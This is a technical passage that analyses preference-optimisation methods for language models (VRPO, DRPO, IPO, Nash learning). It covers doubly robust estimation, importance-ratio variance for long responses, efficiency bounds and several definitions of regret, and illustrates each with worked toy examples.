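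This may help explain why VRPO moved considerably further from the reference policy than DPO at the same β, as measured by the KL divergence, in the film-review simulation. Ye and colleagues therefore had to compare the methods at different values of β.

### What the developer must know about the data

The added terms cancel only if the fresh pairs have the same distribution as the labelled pairs. Having a copy of the model that wrote the responses may not be enough to ensure this. The distributions differ if the developer generated the labelled responses at a temperature of 1 and the fresh ones at 0.7, since temperature controls how random the text is. They also differ if the developer discarded near-ties, or generated many candidates and sent only the best and the worst to annotators.

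A developer using public data usually has to estimate the reference policy. For the summarisation data, Ye and colleagues trained the reference model without the rejected responses, but for the Anthropic dialogues they trained it on both the preferred and the rejected ones. Even a model trained on both does not capture which responses were paired. In the PRISM example, two models answered the question about South Africa's president. A single policy trained on both models' answers would often produce two answers in the same model's style, and the original data may contain no such pairs.

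### Double robustness and the main model

Ye and colleagues also prove that, if the main model is correct, VRPO converges to the true parameter when either the assumed reference policy, π̂, or the auxiliary model is correct. The estimator is doubly robust in this sense.

With unlimited data, the VRPO estimate solves

E_ref[(p\* − p̂) g] + E_π̂[(p̂ − p_θ) g] = 0,

where g is now the gradient of the reward gap at θ. The first expectation covers pairs from the policy that generated the data, and the second covers pairs from the assumed policy. If π̂ is correct, the terms with p̂ cancel and the equation becomes that of the usual fit. If the auxiliary model is correct instead, the first expectation is zero and the equation becomes

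E_π̂[(p\* − p_θ) g] = 0.

If the main model is correct, the true parameter solves this equation for any π̂, because p_θ equals p\* for every pair at that parameter. If the model is wrong, no parameter makes them equal for every pair, and the solution is a compromise that depends on the assumed policy and can be quite different from θ̄.

In the three-answer example, VRPO and the usual fit can rank A and B in opposite orders. Suppose the data come from equal sampling, but the developer believes that the policy produces A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. With a perfect auxiliary model and unlimited data, VRPO converges to the fit for the assumed policy, which puts A above B by 0.17. The usual fit to the same data puts B above A by 0.37. VRPO's ranking agrees with the majority here only because of the particular mistake about the policy. If the developer had instead assumed equal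 sampling when the data came from the 49/49/2 policy, VRPO would have put B first and the usual fit would have put A first.

The theorem also gives VRPO no advantage over DPO in converging to the true parameter. When the main model is correct, the estimate from the usual loss already converges to it without an auxiliary model or any knowledge of the reference policy. Double robustness only limits the harm from the added terms, and it fails if both the auxiliary model and the reference policy are wrong.

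For example, suppose a strong model always gives a good answer, a weak model always gives a bad one, and every record compares the two. People choose the good answer 90% of the time. A developer who pools the models into one policy will generate a good and a bad answer together only half the time. If the auxiliary model predicts 0.85 for the good answer, the equation becomes

(0.90 − 0.85) + 0.5 × (0.85 − p_θ) = 0,

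and its solution is p_θ = 0.95. The fresh pairs have too little weight to balance the correction from the human labels, so VRPO overshoots the true value by as much as the auxiliary model falls short of it. If the auxiliary model predicts 0.80, the solution is p_θ = 1, which no finite reward gap can reach. DPO with a flexible policy class would converge to 0.90 in both cases.

Xu and colleagues prove that DRPO remains consistent when either the preference model or the reference policy is correct, so it does not depend on a correct Bradley-Terry model in the same way. DRPO estimates the probability that one policy's responses are preferred to another's. This probability exists whether or not people's choices follow a reward, so the preference model can be a general one that compares both responses directly.

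## Estimating win probability instead of reward: the doubly robust approach

VRPO still aims at the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. DRPO, which Xu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, changes the target instead. It scores a policy π by its win probability against the reference policy,

W(π) = E[p\*(X, Y, Y')], where Y comes from π and Y' from π_ref.

The reference policy itself scores 0.5. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that this win probability doesn't require a Bradley-Terry model. The data only need to determine p\* for the pairs that the two policies produce.

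In the A, B, C example with equal sampling, a policy that always gives the same answer has a win probability equal to that answer's average win rate, which is 0.55 for A, 0.633 for B and 0.317 for C. The new objective therefore favours B, and it favours A when C is rare. The Bradley-Terry fit gave the same results, but the new objective explicitly includes the opponent.

When the Bradley-Terry model is true, the response with the highest reward also has the highest win probability, so a policy that always chooses that response is best under both objectives. If the policy class doesn't contain such a policy, the two objectives can have different best policies. For example, suppose the reference policy always earns a reward of 0, one policy always earns 1, and another earns 5 with probability 0.4 and −1 otherwise. The last policy has the higher average reward, 1.4, but wins only 56% of comparisons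 against the reference policy, while the policy that always earns 1 wins 73%.

### Other methods without a scalar reward

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximises the probability of winning against μ, the policy that generated the data, minus τ KL(π ‖ π_ref). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates the solution as π_ref reweighted exponentially by each response's average win rate, where the usual solution uses its reward. IPO finds this policy without a preference model, by regressing the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses towards 1/(2τ). It assumes that both responses are drawn independently from μ, that μ and π_ref can produce the same responses, and that the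 policy can be any distribution. Because a win rate cannot exceed 1, the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from π_ref when everyone prefers the same response. If one of two equally likely responses always wins, IPO with τ = 1 gives it a probability of 0.62, while DPO pushes its probability towards 1 for every τ.

Xu and colleagues list IPO as sensitive to a wrong reference policy. A wrong reference policy does affect the penalty, but the opponent is still μ, which IPO doesn't need to know. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives a formula for the solution in which the reference policy and μ have separate roles. Azar and colleagues also report an example with four responses in which IPO picks the one that beats all the others and DPO picks a different one. This cannot be a general difference between the objectives, because with equal sampling and unlimited data DPO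 would also rank IPO's choice first. That response has the highest average win rate, at 0.69, and the next best has 0.50.

General preference models, which can also serve as auxiliary models for VRPO, assume that p\*(x, y, y') and p\*(x, y', y) add to one and that the network is flexible enough to represent p\*. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) note in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that with unlimited data the best fit is p\* itself, regardless of which policy generated the pairs. With limited data, though, the model is most accurate for pairs like those it was trained on. The model also doesn't determine which policy to choose, so choosing one requires an objective such as W(π).

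Nash learning chooses the policy with the highest win probability against its strongest opponent. Kaufmann and colleagues also call this policy a von Neumann winner. The method assumes that the preference model is accurate for any pair of answers the competing policies might produce. With a KL penalty on both players, the solution is unique, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium from game theory. Without the penalty, the solution in the A, B, C example is always to answer A, whatever the reference policy, because a majority prefers A to each alternative.

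Munos and colleagues compared training against a fixed opponent with training against one that changes along with the policy. They used a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. A policy trained only against the starting model beat that model 94% of the time. Policies trained against mixtures of the starting model and their own current version beat it 97% to 99% of the time, and beat the first policy 66% to 84% of the time. The researchers did not tune the methods or intend the experiment to rank them. One possible explanation for the results is that a weak opponent soon loses nearly every comparison, which leaves little signal for further improvement.

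### Three ways to estimate the win probability

Xu and colleagues compare three estimators of W(π) from labelled pairs.

The direct estimator uses a preference model p̂. For each record, it generates responses Y from π and averages the predictions p̂(X, Y, Y₁) and p̂(X, Y, Y₂). The recorded responses serve as the opponents, so the developer doesn't need to know the policy that generated them. The estimator uses the labels only to train p̂, and any error in p̂ directly affects the estimate.

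The importance-weighted estimator uses the labels but no preference model. It gives each recorded response the weight w(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), which makes responses count as often as π would produce them, and averages

½ [ w(Y₁) Z + w(Y₂)(1 − Z) ].

In the example, the policy that always answers A produces A three times as often as the uniform reference policy, so each win by A gets a weight of 3 and wins by B and C get a weight of zero. A third of first responses are A, and they win 55% of the time, so the estimate is 3 × ⅓ × 0.55 = 0.55. If the developer wrongly believes that the reference policy produces A half the time, the weight is 2 and the estimate falls to 0.367.

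The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and adds a weighted average of the preference model's errors on the human labels:

½ { E[p̂(X, Y, Y₁)] + E[p̂(X, Y, Y₂)] } + ½ [ ŵ(Y₁) − ŵ(Y₂) ] [ Z − p̂(X, Y₁, Y₂) ].

The expectations are over responses Y from π, and ŵ is the weight computed with the assumed reference policy π̂. The table gives the value each estimator approaches in the example as the number of records grows. The wrong preference model predicts 0.5 for every pair, and the wrong reference policy produces A half the time.

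| Estimator | Only reference policy wrong | Only preference model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Importance-weighted | 0.367 | 0.55 | 0.367 |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.533 |

### Why one correct model is enough

Let e = p\* − p̂ be the preference model's error on a pair. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of e and of ŵ(Y₁) − ŵ(Y₂), so the two halves of the correction have the same average, and the whole correction averages

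E[ ŵ(Y₁) e(X, Y₁, Y₂) ].

If the preference model is right, the direct estimate is already correct. In that case e is zero for every pair, so the correction averages zero no matter how wrong the weights are.

If the reference policy is right, weighting by w turns an average over reference responses into an average over responses from π. The correction's expected value is then E[e(X, Y, Y₂)] with Y drawn from π, which is the amount by which the direct estimate falls short. In the example, the constant model underestimates A's win rate by 0.05, and the correction is 3 × ⅓ × 0.05 = 0.05.

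If both are wrong, the remaining bias is

E[ (ŵ(Y₁) − w(Y₁)) e(X, Y₁, Y₂) ].

This is a product of two errors, so it is small when both are small. With a weight of 2 instead of 3, it is −1 × ⅓ × 0.05 = −0.017, which gives the 0.533 in the table. But an estimate that uses two wrong models can also be less accurate than an estimate that uses one. If the developer believed that the reference policy produced A only 10% of the time, the weight would be 10 and the estimate would be 0.667, which is further from the truth than the direct estimate of 0.50.

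The argument requires p̂(x, y, y') and p̂(x, y', y) to add up to one. A language model used as a judge may violate this by giving a higher probability to whichever response comes first. If it predicts 0.55 for the first response in every pair, the formula gives 0.60 instead of 0.55 in the example, even with the correct reference policy. Xu and colleagues state that setting p̂ to zero turns their estimator into the importance-weighted one, but the formula would then give 0.05, because the two predictions add up to zero. Their training program avoids the problem by entering every record twice, once in each order, and correcting only the first response each time. The predictions in the two parts then cancel even if they don't add up to one.

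### The efficiency result

Xu and colleagues derive the semiparametric efficiency bound for W(π), the smallest large-sample error that any regular estimator can achieve without assuming a particular form for the preferences or the reference policy. They prove that the doubly robust estimator reaches it under four conditions:

- The ratios π/π_ref and π/π̂ stay below some fixed bound.
- The preference model and the assumed reference policy come from data independent of the records, or from sample splitting.
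- The errors of both models shrink to zero as n grows.
- The product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n.

The last condition holds, for instance, if each model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), which is slower than the n^(−1/2) rate of a simple average. If only one model is correct, the estimator still converges to the true value, but its variance is generally larger than the bound.

In the example, the bound is 0.245/n. The doubly robust estimator with the constant model has variance 0.248/n, about 1% higher, because most preferences involving A are close to even. The importance-weighted estimator's variance is 0.523/n, so it needs more than twice as many labels for the same precision. It counts a win by A as 1.5 and a loss as 0, while the doubly robust estimator counts them as deviations from a prediction.

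The bound applies to a developer who has to learn both p\* and π_ref from the data. With a perfect preference model, the direct estimator's variance in the example would be only 0.0008/n, because it wouldn't use the noisy labels. A developer who knows the reference policy can average the predictions over fresh opponents from that policy, as VRPO does, instead of over the two recorded ones. This lowers the bound to 0.244/n. The gain is negligible here but would be larger if A's win rate varied more between opponents.

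### The DRPO algorithm

DRPO chooses the policy that maximises the doubly robust estimate minus the usual penalty:

maximise Ŵ(π) − β KL(π ‖ π̂).

If the estimate were exact, β = 0.04 would lead DRPO in the A, B, C example to answer B 89% of the time, A 11% and C 0.03%. The next section covers Xu and colleagues' bounds on how far the learned policy can fall short. The training procedure has five steps:

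1. Train or obtain a reference policy and a preference model, and keep both fixed.
2. Add a copy of each record with the responses swapped and the label reversed.
3. For each record, generate a few responses from the current policy. Xu and colleagues used three for summaries and two for dialogues.
4. Raise the probability of generated responses in proportion to how often the preference model expects them to beat the recorded opponent.
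5. Raise the probability of a recorded response if it did better than the preference model predicted, and lower it if it did worse, in proportion to its ratio ŵ.

The fourth step resembles PPO with a win rate as the reward, and the fifth corrects it with human labels. Like VRPO, DRPO generates extra responses during training, but it samples them from the policy being trained instead of the reference policy.

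To stabilise training, Xu and colleagues make three changes to the objective, and two of them weaken the link to the theorem.

The harmless change is to use a pseudo-objective, in which the program treats the ratio π/π̂ times the prediction error as a fixed number and multiplies it by log π(y | x). Since the gradient of π/π̂ equals π/π̂ times the gradient of log π, each update is the same as before. The same technique lets the program use samples from the current policy in step 4. Using only two or three samples adds noise but no bias.

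Clipping weakens the guarantee, leaving DRPO protected against a wrong reference policy but only partly against a wrong preference model. The program replaces any ratio above 2.5 with 2.5 and any ratio below 0.04 with 0.04. If the preference model is right, this does no harm on average, because the model's errors on the labels average zero under any weights. If the preference model is wrong, a correct reference policy no longer removes all the bias. In the example, the true ratio of 3 becomes 2.5, B and C get 0.04 instead of zero, and the estimate with the constant preference model is 0.541 instead of 0.55. More labels would not close this gap.

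The penalty estimate causes a less obvious problem. For a response y from the current policy, let ρ = π̂(y | x) / π(y | x). The program estimates the KL divergence by averaging ρ − 1 − log ρ, as GRPO does, and the expected value of this estimate is exactly KL(π ‖ π̂). But the printed algorithm holds the sampled responses fixed when it differentiates the estimate, so the expected gradient is that of KL(π̂ ‖ π) instead. The two penalties behave differently for responses that the policy stops producing. In the example, a policy that always answers A has KL(π ‖ π̂) = 1.10, but its KL(π̂ ‖ π) is infinite. With β = 0.04 and exact win rates, penalizing KL(π̂ ‖ π) would leave C with a probability of 4%, compared with 0.03% under KL(π ‖ π̂).

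Xu and colleagues also trained their preference models on the same dataset as the policies, to keep the comparison with other methods fair. Without sample splitting, this creates the same memorisation problem as in VRPO.

### Why ratios explode for long responses

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the ratio ŵ is also a product, with one factor per token, and small differences compound. If the policy makes every token of a response 5% more likely than the reference policy does, the ratio is 1.6 after 10 tokens and about 500 after 128, the maximum response length in Xu and colleagues' summarisation experiment.

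Suppose each token is one of two options, which the reference policy picks with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 and the new policy with 0.6 and 0.4. Each token multiplies the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's by 1.2 or 0.8. The average ratio over reference responses is always 1, but the average squared ratio grows by a factor of 1.04 per token. It is about 150 after 128 tokens and about 300 million after 500. A typical reference response of 128 tokens has a ratio of only 0.07, so a few rare responses with huge ratios dominate the estimate. This happens even though the policies are not far apart by the usual measure, with a KL divergence of only 2.6 over 128 tokens.

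Clipping controls the variance but discards much of the correction. After 128 tokens, about 78% of the new policy's responses have ratios above 2.5, and the clipped ratios average about 0.4 over reference responses instead of 1. For long responses, DRPO therefore relies more on its preference model than the theorem implies, and this reliance grows as training moves the policy away from its starting point.

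The efficiency theorem requires bounded ratios but treats the bound as a constant. In this example, the largest possible ratio is 1.2¹²⁸, or about 14 billion. Xu and colleagues show in their proofs that the remaining bias can grow in proportion to this bound. They also acknowledge that, even with clipping, high variance may remain a problem when the two policies differ substantially.

### The same statistics for evaluating models

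The ratios are easier to control when the aim is to rank a fixed set of models. The leaderboard method of Frauen and colleagues combines a preference model, which can be a language model acting as a judge, with a weighted correction from human labels in the same way. But it weights each label by one divided by the probability that a person compares that pair of models on that prompt. If every pair has at least a 10% chance of being compared, no weight exceeds 10, however long the responses are. The person running the leaderboard often sets these probabilities and so knows them exactly. Frauen and colleagues also derive confidence intervals that remain valid with black-box preference models, and rules for choosing which comparisons to pay for on a limited budget.

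The framework includes several scores besides the average win rate, and the choice of score can change the ranking. One of them, rank centrality, is based on an imagined rater who holds one item at a time and keeps switching, more often to items that beat the current one more often. An item's score is the share of time the rater holds it in the long run. For the A, B, C preferences, rank centrality puts A first, with scores of 0.42 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.23 for C, whereas the average win rate with equal sampling puts B first. Correcting for estimation error makes either score more accurate but gives no basis for choosing between them.

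The ratios also stay bounded for best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* studies the probability that this response beats an ordinary response from a reference policy. The returned response is one of N draws from the original model, so its probability under best-of-N is at most N times its probability under the original model. With N = 16, no ratio to the original model exceeds 16, even for a response thousands of tokens long.

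## Which regret guarantees hold

A regret bound limits how far a learned policy can fall short of the best policy. The best policy depends on the objective, and researchers use at least three.

### Three definitions of regret

If people's choices follow a reward r\*, the regret of a policy π in expected reward is

max J(π') − J(π), where J(π) = E[r\*(X, Y)] and Y comes from π.

The maximum is over the benchmark policies π'. Regret in win probability replaces J with W, the probability of beating the reference policy. A third definition takes the highest probability with which any policy beats π and subtracts one half. This regret is zero if no policy beats π more than half the time.

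The A, B, C example shows how much the choice matters. The last two columns use a fitted Bradley-Terry reward as if it were the true one.

| Policy | Regret in win probability, equal sampling | Regret against any opponent | Reward fitted with equal sampling | Reward fitted with rates 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.083 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Always C | 0.317 | 0.45 | 1.43 | 1.32 |

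No reward function reproduces these preferences, so regret in expected reward has no true value here. The policy with zero regret differs between the two fitted rewards.

Two smaller differences between definitions of regret are whether they subtract the KL penalty from the objective and whether the benchmark is the best policy overall or only the best in the policy class.

Xu and colleagues' proofs use the fact that, when the Bradley-Terry model is true, a bound on one kind of regret can imply a bound on another. If all rewards lie in a range of width R and the policy class contains the policy that always gives the best response, regret in expected reward is at most regret in win probability divided by σ(R)(1 − σ(R)). If regret in win probability is 0.01, regret in expected reward is at most 0.10 when R is 2 and at most 1.5 when R is 5. The bound is weaker for larger R because a response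 that already wins almost every comparison can become much better without winning many more.

### The baseline when the reward model is correct

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the case in which nothing is misspecified. People follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features φ(x, y). Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a small regularisation term, their bound on regret in expected reward is

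√(d/n) × ‖Σ^(−1/2) (E[φ(X, Y\*)] − v)‖,

where Y\* is the best response, v is a fixed baseline vector and Σ is the average outer product of the feature differences between the two responses in a record. The second factor measures data coverage. It is small if the comparisons vary a lot in the features that set the best responses apart from the baseline, and large if they rarely do. With 4,096 features, √(d/n) is 0.20 for 100,000 comparisons and 0.064 for a million.

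The bound applies to a pessimistic policy, which maximises the lowest average reward among all parameter values consistent with the data. A policy that maximises the fitted reward has no such guarantee. For example, let A, B and C have true rewards 1, 0 and −1, and suppose the data contain many comparisons of A with B but only one of C with B. C wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fit gives C the highest reward the model allows, so the policy that maximises the fitted reward always chooses C and has a regret of 2. Its average regret is therefore at least 0.54, however many times annotators compare A with B. A pessimistic policy would choose A, because the true reward of C could still be very low.

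With pessimism, the data only have to cover the best policy well, rather than every policy that might score highly under the fitted model. The KL penalty gives some of the same protection, but less as β falls.

### The VRPO bound

Ye and colleagues do not use pessimism. They assume instead that H, the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss, has a smallest eigenvalue λ above zero, so the data must give some information about every parameter. Let J(θ) be the average true reward of the policy that parameter θ produces, and R(θ) its regret compared with the optimal policy. Their theorem states that the usual estimate θ̂ satisfies

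E[R(θ̂)] = R(θ̄) + ½ trace( Var(θ̂) (−∇²J(θ̄)) ) + a remainder of order d^(3/2) / (n^(3/2) λ³).

The same formula holds for VRPO's estimate θ̃, with Var(θ̃) in place of Var(θ̂). (The printed theorem omits the factor ½, although the proof includes it.)

R(θ̄) is the regret that would remain with unlimited labels, and it is the same for both methods. Regret bounds for misspecified models often contain a fixed term like this. For learning from observed rewards, *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) bounds the total regret over K episodes by a term of order √K + Kζ, where ζ measures the error of the best model in the class. The bound on average regret per episode therefore falls towards a multiple of ζ instead of zero.

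The variance term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and VRPO's claimed improvement to the bound applies only to this term. The remainder shrinks faster but can be large at realistic sample sizes. With 4,096 parameters, 100,000 labels and λ = 0.1, it is about 8 before constant factors, which could exceed the range of the rewards.

Ye and colleagues state that the theorem holds whether or not the model is correct, but its regret is measured in expected reward, so r\* must exist. The theorem can therefore cover a wrong link function, random label flips or a reward family that is too small, but not cyclic preferences or the A, B, C example.

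### The condition that the best fit is also the best policy

The proof expands J around θ̄:

J(θ̄) − J(θ) ≈ −∇J(θ̄)ᵀ(θ − θ̄) + ½ (θ − θ̄)ᵀ (−∇²J(θ̄)) (θ − θ̄).

Ye and colleagues assume that θ̄ also maximises J within the model class. (They write "minimizer" in their list of conditions, but their proof uses a maximiser.) The gradient ∇J(θ̄) is then zero and −∇²J(θ̄) has no negative eigenvalues, so an estimator with lower variance has lower regret if we ignore the remainder.

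This assumption is much stronger than it looks, because θ̄ minimises the cross-entropy loss and need not maximise the average reward. The assumption can fail even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. For example, if two responses have rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy produces them equally often, and β = 1, then the best-fitting reward gap is 1 and DPO's policy chooses the better response 73% of the time. A larger gap would give a higher average reward, so θ̄ does not maximise J.

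Variance has no effect on average reward in this example. The learned policy chooses the better response with probability equal to the share of annotators who chose it, and this share averages 73% at any sample size. The variance term in the expansion is positive, but the first-order term cancels it exactly.

When the model is correct, subtracting the KL penalty from J resolves the problem, because θ̄ gives the policy that maximises the penalised objective. But VRPO then has no variance to remove. When the model is wrong, VRPO can reduce the variance, but θ̄ may not be the best parameter for the policy.

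The two requirements can still hold together, as they do in the earlier length example because it is symmetric. Half of the prompts favour long answers and the other half favour short ones equally strongly, so every weight on length gives the same average reward. A weight of zero fits best and has no penalty. The 18% reduction in variance from VRPO therefore lowers the penalised regret by about 18% in large samples.

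An asymmetric version gives the opposite result. Suppose the long answer's reward is 1 higher than the short answer's on 70% of prompts and 4 lower on the other 30%. The short answer is better by 0.5 on average, but people choose the long answer in 52% of comparisons, because a gap of 4 shifts their choices only about twice as much as a gap of 1. The best fit therefore favours long answers, and with β = 0.1 the resulting policy writes them about two thirds of the time.

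With 1,000 records, a perfect auxiliary model and an exact average over fresh pairs, VRPO reduces the variance of the estimated weight by about 21%. The usual fit favours short answers by chance in 22% of datasets, while VRPO does so in 19%. VRPO's lower variance reduces the average reward, though only by about 0.002, because the estimate settles more reliably on a parameter that leads to the wrong choice.

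### Why the relaxed theorem does not settle the matter

In their supplement, Ye and colleagues describe the assumption about θ̄ as restrictive and offer a version of the theorem without it. The new version adds a bias term,

b(θ̂) = −∇J(θ̄)ᵀ (E[θ̂] − θ̄),

which is of order 1/n, like the variance term. They claim that this term is no larger in absolute value for VRPO than for the usual estimator, and conclude that VRPO has a lower bound on regret. The proof does not establish either point.

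The proof expands the gradient of the loss to second order, which brings in the loss's third derivatives, but a later line replaces these with second derivatives. The substitution matters because the matrix of second derivatives has no negative eigenvalues at θ̄, so lower variance would imply a smaller trace. Third derivatives can have either sign. For the logistic loss, they are positive when the fitted gap is negative and negative when it is positive. Suppose two directions contribute +3 and −3 to the bias, for a total of zero. Reducing the variance in the first direction might change its contribution to +2. The total would then be −1, which is larger in magnitude even though no variance had increased.

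The proof also replaces the observed curvature of the loss with its average. This omits the covariance between the gradient and curvature of each record's loss, which contributes to the bias at order 1/n when the model is wrong.

Even a correct proof that the bias term shrinks would not guarantee lower regret, because the term can be negative, and shrinking a negative term toward zero raises regret. Without the assumption about θ̄, −∇²J(θ̄) may also have negative eigenvalues, so the variance term need not fall with the variance. The asymmetric length example shows that lower variance does not always mean lower regret. VRPO's guarantee is therefore about the accuracy of the estimate of θ̄, and it extends to regret only where θ̄ is also the best parameter for the objective.

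### The DRPO bound on win probability

DRPO avoids this mismatch because it maximises an estimate of the same quantity that defines its regret. Let e_ref be the root mean squared relative error of the assumed reference policy and e_pref the root mean squared error of the preference model. Without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, Xu and colleagues prove that the regret in win probability, compared with the best policy in the class, is

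O( β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_ref × e_pref ).

v measures the complexity of the policy class. As in the efficiency result, both models must come from independent data and the ratios must stay below some bound M. Here, the bound must hold for every policy in the class.

The learned policy has the highest estimated win probability after the penalty, so its true regret is at most twice the largest estimation error over the class, plus a term for the penalty. As for a single policy, the largest error has a random part of order √(v/n) and a bias proportional to the product of the two models' errors. The regret therefore goes to zero as n grows if β also goes to zero and either model is correct. Unlike the VRPO bound, this one has no fixed term for people's departure from the Bradley-Terry model, unless the preference model itself assumes Bradley-Terry.

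The constants, however, can be large. The appendix shows that the random part is closer to M√(v log M / n) and that M also multiplies the product of errors. In the earlier two-option token example, M is 6.2 after ten tokens. With v = 100 and 100,000 labels, the random part is then about 0.26, ignoring further constants. After 128 tokens, M is 14 billion and the bound is uninformative, because regret in win probability cannot exceed 1. The complexity v also tends to grow with the number of weights in a network, and a language model usually has far more weights than there are labels.

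The bound on the ratios also restricts the policy class. A policy that always gives the best response can belong to the class only if the reference policy produces that response with probability at least 1/M. A developer could exclude policies that fail this condition, but the regret bound would then compare the learned policy with a weaker benchmark. The theorem covers the unclipped estimator, so the bound does not include the bias from the clipping that DRPO uses in practice.

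Low regret against the reference policy does not guarantee that a policy does well against other opponents. With equal sampling, always answering B has no regret in win probability, but it loses to A 55% of the time. A guarantee against any opponent requires the preference model to be accurate on every pair, as Nash learning assumes. If the preference model's error never exceeds ε, a policy that is unbeatable according to the model wins at least 0.5 − ε of comparisons against any opponent.

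### When DRPO's bound beats those for PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues also compare the methods when the Bradley-Terry model is true and the policy class contains the best policy. Regret is now measured in expected reward, and e_r is the root mean squared error of the fitted reward. The table leaves out constants and the smaller v/n terms.

| Method | Bound on regret in expected reward |
|---|---|
| DRPO | β + √(v/n) + e_ref × e_r |
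| PPO | β + √(v/n) + e_r |
| DPO | exp(−c/β) + (1/β)√(v/n) + e_ref |

DPO's bound needs further assumptions. The policy class must be able to express the true reward, the true and assumed reference policies must both give every response at least some minimum probability, and the best response to each prompt must have a reward at least c higher than any other. To keep the first two terms small, β should shrink like c / log n. (The paper prints a value of β that grows with log n, which would push the first term towards 1.)

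DRPO's advantage is clearest when both models improve slowly with more data. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), each is 0.1 with 10,000 labels, ignoring constants. DRPO's bound contains their product, 0.01, which is the same order as 1/√n, while the PPO and DPO bounds still contain an error of 0.1.

If the developer knows the reference policy, e_ref is zero and DRPO's bound is better than PPO's but no better than DPO's, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the reward error shrinks like 1/√n, DRPO and PPO have the same rate. If e_ref is above 1, which can easily happen with long responses, multiplying by it makes DRPO's bound worse than PPO's. In the two-option example, if the reference policy picks each token with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 but the developer assumes 0.6 and 0.4, e_ref is about 12 after 128 tokens.

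A smaller upper bound also does not prove that a method performs better, because the other method's bound may be loose. Xu and colleagues argue that their bounds are tight, and state that DPO cannot converge to the optimum if the error in the reference policy stays constant. The second claim is not true in general when β shrinks. The earlier example had two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0. If the developer wrongly assumes that the reference policy gives the better one only 20% of the time, DPO still learns a reward gap of 1, given a fully flexible policy class and unlimited labels. At β = 0.1, its policy chooses the better response 99.98% of the time, so its regret is 0.0002, although e_ref as defined for DPO's bound is about 1.1.

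### From cross-entropy loss to preference accuracy

Wills and colleagues bound a different quantity, the excess risk of a DPO-style fit to a limited number of records. They consider ReLU networks whose scores are clipped to lie between −B and B, and assume that both responses in each record come independently from the same distribution. This need not be the reference policy that DPO uses. With probability at least 1 − η, the excess risk of the network that minimises the loss on n records is at most

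network error + I(f\*)/24 + 8ℛ_n + 2 log(1 + e^(2B)) √( log(2/η) / (2n) ).

The network error and the triangle-curl term, I(f\*)/24, also appear in the earlier bound for unlimited labels. Of the two, a larger network reduces only the network error. ℛ_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks can fit random labels and usually rises with their size. If training stops before reaching the minimum, the bound also includes the remaining optimisation error.

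The last term alone takes a lot of data to shrink. With B = 5 and η = 0.05, it is 0.086 for 100,000 records, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 1.8 million records. For comparison, always predicting 0.50 has an excess risk of at most 0.69. Wills and colleagues do not choose a network size that balances the first and third terms, so the theorem gives no overall rate of convergence.

They then convert excess risk into accuracy with a standard calibration inequality:

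best possible accuracy − accuracy of the fit ≤ √(2 × excess risk).

For a single pair, choosing the less popular response lowers expected accuracy by at most twice the error in the predicted probability. Pinsker's inequality limits that error to the square root of half the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, and averaging over pairs gives the result. An excess risk of 0.02 therefore limits the loss in accuracy to 0.20. If the best possible accuracy is 75%, the fit is guaranteed at least 55%, only slightly better than guessing. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.02 would require an excess risk of 0.0002.

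The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound. In the A, B, C example with equal sampling, the excess risk is 0.039, so the inequality allows a loss of up to 0.28. The fit gets only the order of A and B wrong. That pair makes up 22% of the records, and the error adds a loss of 0.10 on each of those records, so the overall loss is 0.022.

In DPO, a policy counts as correct on a pair if the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher than under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer with probability 0.01 and a bad one with probability 0.50, and training changes these to 0.002 and 0.05. The ratio of good to bad has doubled, so the policy counts as correct, but it now produces the good answer less often, and the bad one is still 25 times as likely. The probability that these two answers lost has moved to other answers, which may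 be better or worse. Wills and colleagues therefore say that accuracy alone does not establish that responses have improved.

### Regret when people value responses differently

Pooled preferences may not follow any single reward even when each person's do, but regret can sometimes still be defined. If each person's utility is on a common scale, the average utility across people is a natural objective. Gölz and colleagues use it to define distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the learned policy.

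"Distortion of AI Alignment" assumes that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with choice probability σ(k × utility gap) for utilities between 0 and 1. A larger k makes choices more consistent. The paper defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the learned policy. It proves that no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2 for large k, and that Nash learning achieves this limit. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about k without a KL penalty. With a penalty, their distortion can grow exponentially in k or even be unbounded, depending on how the comparison pairs were sampled.

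A simple example shows how the loss arises. Let k = 10, and suppose 60% of people value answer A at 0.3 and B at 0, while 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. People in the larger group choose A 95% of the time and those in the smaller group almost never do, so A wins 57% of comparisons even though its average utility is 0.18 and B's is 0.40.

DPO, win-probability methods and Nash learning would all favour A here. Comparisons show which answer people prefer but not how much they would gain from it, because a strong preference and a moderate one both produce nearly certain choices. The regret of 0.22 in average utility would remain even with unlimited labels and a perfect preference model, and neither variance reduction nor double robustness would lower it.

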